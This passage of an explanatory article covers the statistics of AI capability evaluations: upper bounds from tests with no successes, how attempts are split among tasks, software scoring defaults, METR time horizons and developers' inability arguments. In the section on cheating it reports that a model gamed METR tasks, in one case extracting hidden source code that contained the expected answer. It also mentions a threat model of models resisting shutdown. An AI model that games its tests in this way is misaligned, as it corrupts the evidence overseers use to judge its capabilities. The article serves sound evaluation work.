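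Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare responses in stages. They keep the prompts with the most extreme responses, generate similar prompts, and repeat. If each stage keeps the top tenth, three stages reach the most extreme one in a thousand. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, but they studied behaviours that vary by degree, such as response length. An exercise scored only as success or failure has no intermediate stages, so the evaluator would need a measure of partial progress. The estimated probability also applies only to the artificial distribution they drew prompts from, and they warn against reading it as a rate in actual use.

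A developer that has already released a similar model can get more realistic inputs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes estimating how often a new model will misbehave by having it continue the openings of past conversations. This method suits a claim about the mean over ordinary use, but it doesn't bound the success of an attacker searching for the best task. Eshra and colleagues note that it also loses precision when the behaviour is very rare.

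### What holds real attackers back

The maximum can greatly overstate the risk, because it assumes an attacker who finds the model's best task at no cost. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* argues that criminals who want money must earn more from the average attack than it costs, including the cost of finding victims, and that they can't tell in advance which victims will be profitable. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and criminals need one attack in 20 to pay off, they need a clue that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among unprofitable ones. For comparison, a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

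A clue of that quality would raise an attacker's chance of picking a solvable task in population B from 1% to about 13%. If only one task in 100,000 were solvable, the same clue would raise the chance to only about 1 in 7,000. Herley, in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, finds that as good targets become rarer, the fraction of them that a criminal can profitably attack falls dramatically. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing passwords from the names of people's dogs. An attacker may occasionally get into a bank account this way, but learning a million dogs' names would cost far more than the accounts are worth.

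Defenders can also prevent retries. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, distinguish environments that an attacker can reset from those where earlier attempts have lasting effects. Somebody analysing a program on their own computer can start again freely, whereas a login page may lock the account after a few failures. In the second kind of environment, they allow the attacker only one try, but the attacker can prepare elsewhere first. With eight hours of computing on one advanced chip and no outside help, Wei and colleagues improved an agent's performance on a set of practice exercises by more than 40% relative to its starting level, so p may be higher by the time of the real attack.

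Cost offers less protection when a model does the work. Carlini and colleagues found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD during a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total. The successful run cost under $50, but they point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. To avoid wasting runs, they first had the model rank each file by how likely it was to contain a flaw, so the model also supplied the clue about where to look. An attacker who wants to sabotage a power company also may not care about making a profit.

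A developer can allow for imperfect knowledge by assuming a limit on how selective attackers are and applying the earlier formula for biased selection of test tasks. If attackers are at most ten times as likely to choose one task as another, the bound on their success rate for one try rises from 7.2% to 43.7%. Experts would have to justify the factor of ten, since the test results contain no information about how attackers choose.

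The success rate is only one part of the risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) combines it with the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, and the harm from a successful attack. With 20 attackers making five attempts each, a success rate of 7.2% would mean about seven successful attacks a year, and 43.7% would mean about 44. A model that makes attempts cheaper could lead to more of them without changing any task's success probability, and an evaluator who measures only success rates would not detect this.

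## Planning the test, wording the result and checking published claims

An evaluator who knows which claim an argument needs can plan the test around it. Suppose the budget allows 1,000 attempts and the model fails them all. The evaluator could have divided the attempts among tasks in several ways, which lead to different 95% upper bounds:

| Design | Average over the tested tasks | Any one tested task | Average over the population | Share of the population with p ≥ 10% |
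| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 task, 1,000 attempts | 0.30% | 0.30% | 95% | 95% |
| 40 tasks, 25 attempts each | 0.30% | 11.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% |
| 200 tasks, 5 attempts each | 0.30% | 45% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 tasks, 1 attempt each | 0.30% | 95% | 0.30% | 3.0% |

The bound on the average over the tested tasks is the same in every row because it depends only on the total number of attempts. The first design is best for a necessary step, and the last is best for a claim about the population of tasks.

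Making one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks gives a tighter upper bound on the share of tasks the model solves only one time in ten than the 40-task design does. A single attempt misses 90% of such tasks, but the larger design includes 25 times as many of them. For an attacker who retries, the upper bound on the chance of at least one success in 25 tries at a random task is 7.2% whether the evaluator used 40, 200 or 1,000 tasks.

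The last row requires 1,000 separate random draws. If the tasks came from only 40 templates, the assumption-free bound on the population average would still be 7.2%.

### Working back from the bound

The evaluator can also start from the bound that the safety case needs. To show with 95% confidence that the population average is below 1%, they need 299 random tasks without a success, since 0.99^299 is just under 5%. For the same bound on a necessary step, they need 299 failures and no successes at that step.

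The plan should cover what happens if the model solves a task, because even a model with a true average of 0.1% has a 26% chance of at least one success in 299 single attempts. With one success, the 1% bound requires 473 tasks, so the evaluator has to choose between 299 and 473 before starting. Starting with 299 and extending to 473 only after a success raises the chance of wrongly passing a model whose average is 1% from 5% to about 7.6%.

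Some evaluators lower the sampling temperature to make results more repeatable, but Miller advises against this. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions with success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a temperature of zero, every probability above one half becomes 1 and the rest become 0. This eliminates W but triples B, from 1/12 to 1/4. In an inability test, it also hides successes, because the model never solves a question that it used to get right 30% of the time, while an attacker who raises the temperature will still get those successes.

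### What a task costs

The designs all use 1,000 attempts, but their costs differ. If a new exercise costs $5,000 to write and check and an attempt costs $20, then 40 exercises with 25 attempts each cost $220,000, 200 exercises with five attempts each cost $1.02 million, and 1,000 exercises with one attempt each cost $5.02 million.

Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the number of attempts per task that makes the variance of a score smallest for a fixed budget. Let a task cost t and an attempt cost a. A test with K tasks and n attempts at each costs K(t + na), and its score has variance (B + W/n)/K. Multiplying the two removes K:

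(B + W/n)(t + na) = Bt + Wa + nBa + Wt/n.

Only the last two terms depend on n, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. That gives

best n = √[(W/B) × (t/a)].

In the programming study, W/B was about 0.28, so the best n was 0.53 times the square root of the cost ratio t/a. Repeating attempts becomes worthwhile when a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an attempt, and five attempts are best when it costs 88 times as much. The exact number of attempts matters little. If the ratio were 880, the best n would be about 16, but Zhou and colleagues calculate that staying at five would widen the interval by only 1.3%. If the ratio were 8.8, using five attempts instead of the best number would widen it by 9%.

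For the $5,000 exercises, t/a is 250. With ρ = 0.7, W/B is 0.43 and the best n is about ten attempts per exercise. The $220,000 would then buy 42 exercises, and the interval would be only about 1% narrower than with 40 exercises and 25 attempts each.

The formula is for a model that solves some of the tasks. If the evaluator expects only failures, the best n depends on which bound is being reported. Repeats don't lower the assumption-free bound on the population average, so a single attempt per task is best for that bound. However, the money saved buys only three more exercises, which lowers the bound from 7.2% to 6.7%. For the bound on the share of tasks that the model solves at least one time in ten, the best n at these prices is about 33. Cutting the attempts from 25 to ten would raise that bound from 7.8% to 10.6%, even with the two extra exercises. So 25 attempts per task can be sensible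 when tasks are expensive.

Zhou and colleagues consider the cost formula illustrative, because real costs vary between problems and models. They think the main reason to repeat runs on their benchmark is to measure B and W separately, which is impossible with one run per problem. They recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem. When they ran such a pilot on half of their problems, it predicted ρ on the other half with an average error of about 0.1. But a pilot can't provide an estimate of ρ if the model fails every run.

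### What the software calculates

Many evaluators take the standard error from their software. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation program, an epoch is one pass through all the tasks. According to the institute's *Scoring Metrics*, Inspect by default first averages each task's scores over the epochs. Its `stderr()` metric then uses one average per task, so it fits a population claim. An evaluator can also group the tasks by family with the `cluster` option. None of the built-in metrics calculates the standard error for a fixed-task claim, √(W/(Kn)), so the evaluator has to write a metric for it.

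If the evaluator switches off the averaging, `stderr()` treats every attempt as a separate observation. For the earlier example model, which solves 10 of the 40 tasks 80% of the time each, the standard error falls from 5.6 points to the pooled figure of 1.26, which is wrong for both kinds of claim.

When every attempt fails, `stderr()` is zero with either setting. For success-or-failure scores, the documentation recommends `ci_wilson()`, which still works in this case. In the running example, the upper limit of its 95% interval is 8.8% with averaging and 0.38% without. These limits are slightly higher than the 7.2% and 0.30% in the table because the interval is two-sided. A reviewer who sees 0.38% should ask whether somebody switched off the averaging.

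Evaluators can also combine a task's scores in ways other than averaging. In Inspect, the `mode` option keeps the most common score. If a model solves every task 20% of the time and the evaluator runs five epochs, `mode` lowers the expected score from 20% to about 6%, because a task counts as solved only if the model succeeds at least three times out of five. This makes `mode` a bad choice for an inability argument, where occasional successes matter most. The `max` option counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

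The LM Evaluation Harness, another evaluation program, uses only the first repeat's score by default. An evaluator who ran 25 repeats with this setting could report no successes even though the model had solved several tasks on later attempts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Best Practices for Evaluations* warns that a custom metric in Inspect will give wrong results over several epochs (repeats) if it reads scores from a task's metadata, because Inspect doesn't average those scores.

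### Wording the result

The wording should name the set of tasks, the test setup and the bound. The table shows how the evaluator might word three valid claims for the power company example, followed by an invalid one.

| Claim | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Tested tasks | "We ran the model 25 times on each of the 40 capture-the-flag exercises in the appendix, with its safeguards removed, our standard scaffold and a two-hour limit. It failed all 1,000 attempts. In this setup, its average success rate over these 40 exercises is below 0.30%, and its success rate on each one is below 11.3% (95% upper bounds). We draw no conclusion about other exercises." |
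| Population | "We drew 40 exercises at random from all those that meet the definition in the appendix. The model failed every attempt, with its safeguards removed, our standard scaffold and a two-hour limit. In this setup, its average success rate over all exercises that meet the definition is below 7.2% (95% upper bound). It may still solve some of them every time." |
| Necessary step | "In our risk model, the attacker needs the AI model to take over the gateway computer. The AI model failed 25 out of 25 attempts on a copy of the gateway, with its safeguards removed, our standard scaffold and a two-hour limit. If the risk model is right, an attack that makes one attempt at the gateway in this setup has less than an 11.3% chance of success (95% upper bound)." |
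| Faulty | "The model failed all 1,000 attempts, so its success rate on cyber tasks is below 0.30% (95% confidence)." |

The faulty version applies the bound for 40 particular exercises to cyber tasks in general. It leaves out the number of tasks, so readers can't correct the mistake, and it doesn't describe the setup.

Readers can check a result with no successes by multiplying the bound by the number of tasks. By the rule of three, the product is about 3 for a valid population bound. Here 7.2% times 40 is 2.9, but 0.30% times 40 is 0.12, so the 0.30% bound is based on the number of attempts.

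The wording of a result should also include the number of task families. Miller suggests printing the number of questions and the number of clusters alongside each standard error. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages raises the standard error in Miller's data from 0.44 to 1.34.

The second wording is the most tempting to misuse, because its first sentence is false for most real tests. An evaluator who chose the exercises by hand can replace that sentence with a description of how they chose them, but should then call the 7.2% a bound for tasks chosen that way.

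### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, summarizes a model's performance as a time horizon. It estimates how long each task in its collection would take a human expert, then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. A short horizon can be evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

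METR's published intervals are suitable for a population claim. In a March note, METR (2026) describes about 230 tasks in about 80 families, typically with eight attempts at each task. To calculate an interval, METR resamples the families, then the tasks within them, then the attempts, and it gives tasks from large families less weight. The intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, and METR identifies the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty.

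A given model's probability of success varies a great deal from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. ρ would be 0.67 if the mixed tasks all had p = 1/2, and higher if their success probabilities varied.

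The version of the test that METR released in January 2026 has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, up from 14. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR (2026) acknowledged that it had no rigid criteria for selecting tasks, and that the new ones probably came from a slightly different distribution. Resampling can't account for a change in the population of tasks. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, to just below the old interval.

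That release also shows how a population interval can hide a difference on a fixed set of tasks. METR had moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, and it ran five models on the same tasks with both programs to see whether the move had changed the results. All the new estimates fell within the old intervals, but METR pointed out that those intervals overstate the variation between runs because they allow for new tasks. When it compared the scores task by task, it found that GPT-4o and o3 had done significantly better with Vivaria.

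The intervals leave out some other errors. For example, METR treats its estimates of how long the tasks take people as exact. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in these estimates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the intervals for the horizons widened by 14%.

### From a time horizon to a limited capability

In November 2025, METR used a time horizon to argue that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little risk. It tested the model on 170 tasks, with 385 attempts at the longer ones, and estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR concluded that models OpenAI might build in the following six months were unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or to survive independently while people tried to shut them down.

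The interval supports only the first step of this argument, which generalizes from the tested tasks to similar software tasks. METR then extrapolated the trend in earlier models to a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and assumed a ceiling of 20 hours. It warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend. The last step, from software tasks to real research and survival, relied on experience that AI agents do worse in messy conditions. For example, agents that could solve hour-long programming tasks had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

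A model with a horizon below 20 hours may still complete some 20-hour tasks. METR also reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 30 minutes. If the curve through the two horizons continues to 20 hours, the model would succeed on about 16% of tasks that long. That rate would be alarming for a cyberattack that somebody can retry. It matters less for METR's conclusion, because both harms require reliability. A researcher who has to check and correct everything a model writes is unlikely to become ten times as fast.

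METR also reported failures like those in the running example. The model failed all five attempts at each of two programming tasks that would take a person more than 20 hours, but three of the five attempts at each task used an earlier version. Five failures by one version would give an upper bound of 45% on its success rate at a task, whereas the final version's two failures give a bound of 78%. METR reasonably treated these results as a check on the horizon and not as the main evidence.

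### When the model cheats

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol used the newer collection of 228 tasks, on which METR's standard procedure is six attempts per task. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

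| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Each interval accounts for the choice of tasks and for chance in the attempts, but only under one scoring rule. The first interval doesn't include the other two estimates. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring how often the model completes tasks as intended. In an inability argument, however, a cheating attempt is closer to missing data, because nobody knows whether the model could have solved the task without cheating. Leaving these attempts out gives an upper limit of more than a year of continuous work, which is too high to be a practical limit.

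METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities, that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. The conclusion therefore depends on the new model resembling earlier ones, and the time horizon intervals contribute little to it.

METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve both this report and the one on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR says it did not change its conclusions in response to their review. A reviewer should look for this kind of disclosure, because a developer with the right to block a report can affect which results become public.

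### A survey in place of tasks

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research. Its evidence included a survey of the model's users. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and judged the evidence inadequate, partly because the survey was too small and its questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

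The units of observation here are the people who answered. If 20 people all say that a model can't do their job, up to 14% of similar people might disagree, by the same calculation as for tasks. If one of the 20 didn't answer and would have disagreed, the bound rises to 22%. These figures hold only if the respondents are a random sample and form their opinions independently, which is doubtful for colleagues who discuss the same model. Even an accurate survey measures only opinions, and METR notes from its own research that people are poorly calibrated on such questions.

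METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It had further evidence by then, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in an important field. It also objected that the argument considered only full automation, when a model that greatly accelerates research without replacing researchers could be dangerous too.

### Where developers still argue inability

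OpenAI no longer makes this argument about cyberattacks for its strongest models. It had placed GPT-5.6 Sol below its highest level of cyber risk, "Critical", but later announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". That wording is right when the evidence doesn't put an upper bound below the threshold. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI now relies on protections against misuse.

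Anthropic still argues that its models can't replace the specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for Claude Mythos 5.1, points to the heavy dependence on labour-intensive evaluations. The most recent automated test for this threshold that MCNAIR knew of was an RNA design task from May 2026, introduced with an earlier model. Tests that need many hours of expert work usually have few tasks, so even if the model failed all of them, the upper bound on its success rate across the population of tasks would be loose. Anthropic's conclusion therefore has to rest mainly on expert judgement of the model's weaknesses.

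The other main area is automated AI research. In July 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 5 did not reach the company's threshold for this capability and was not close to substituting for its researchers and engineers. That claim covers a wide range of work, much of which software can't score. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was already speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outside readers can't check this assessment the way they can check a time horizon.

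METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks to its public tests, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). To interpret this result, a reviewer would need to know how many designs the models produced and how many different assignments they received. Thirty independent failures by one model at a single assignment would put its success rate on that assignment below 9.5%, but would count as only one task as evidence about research judgement in general.
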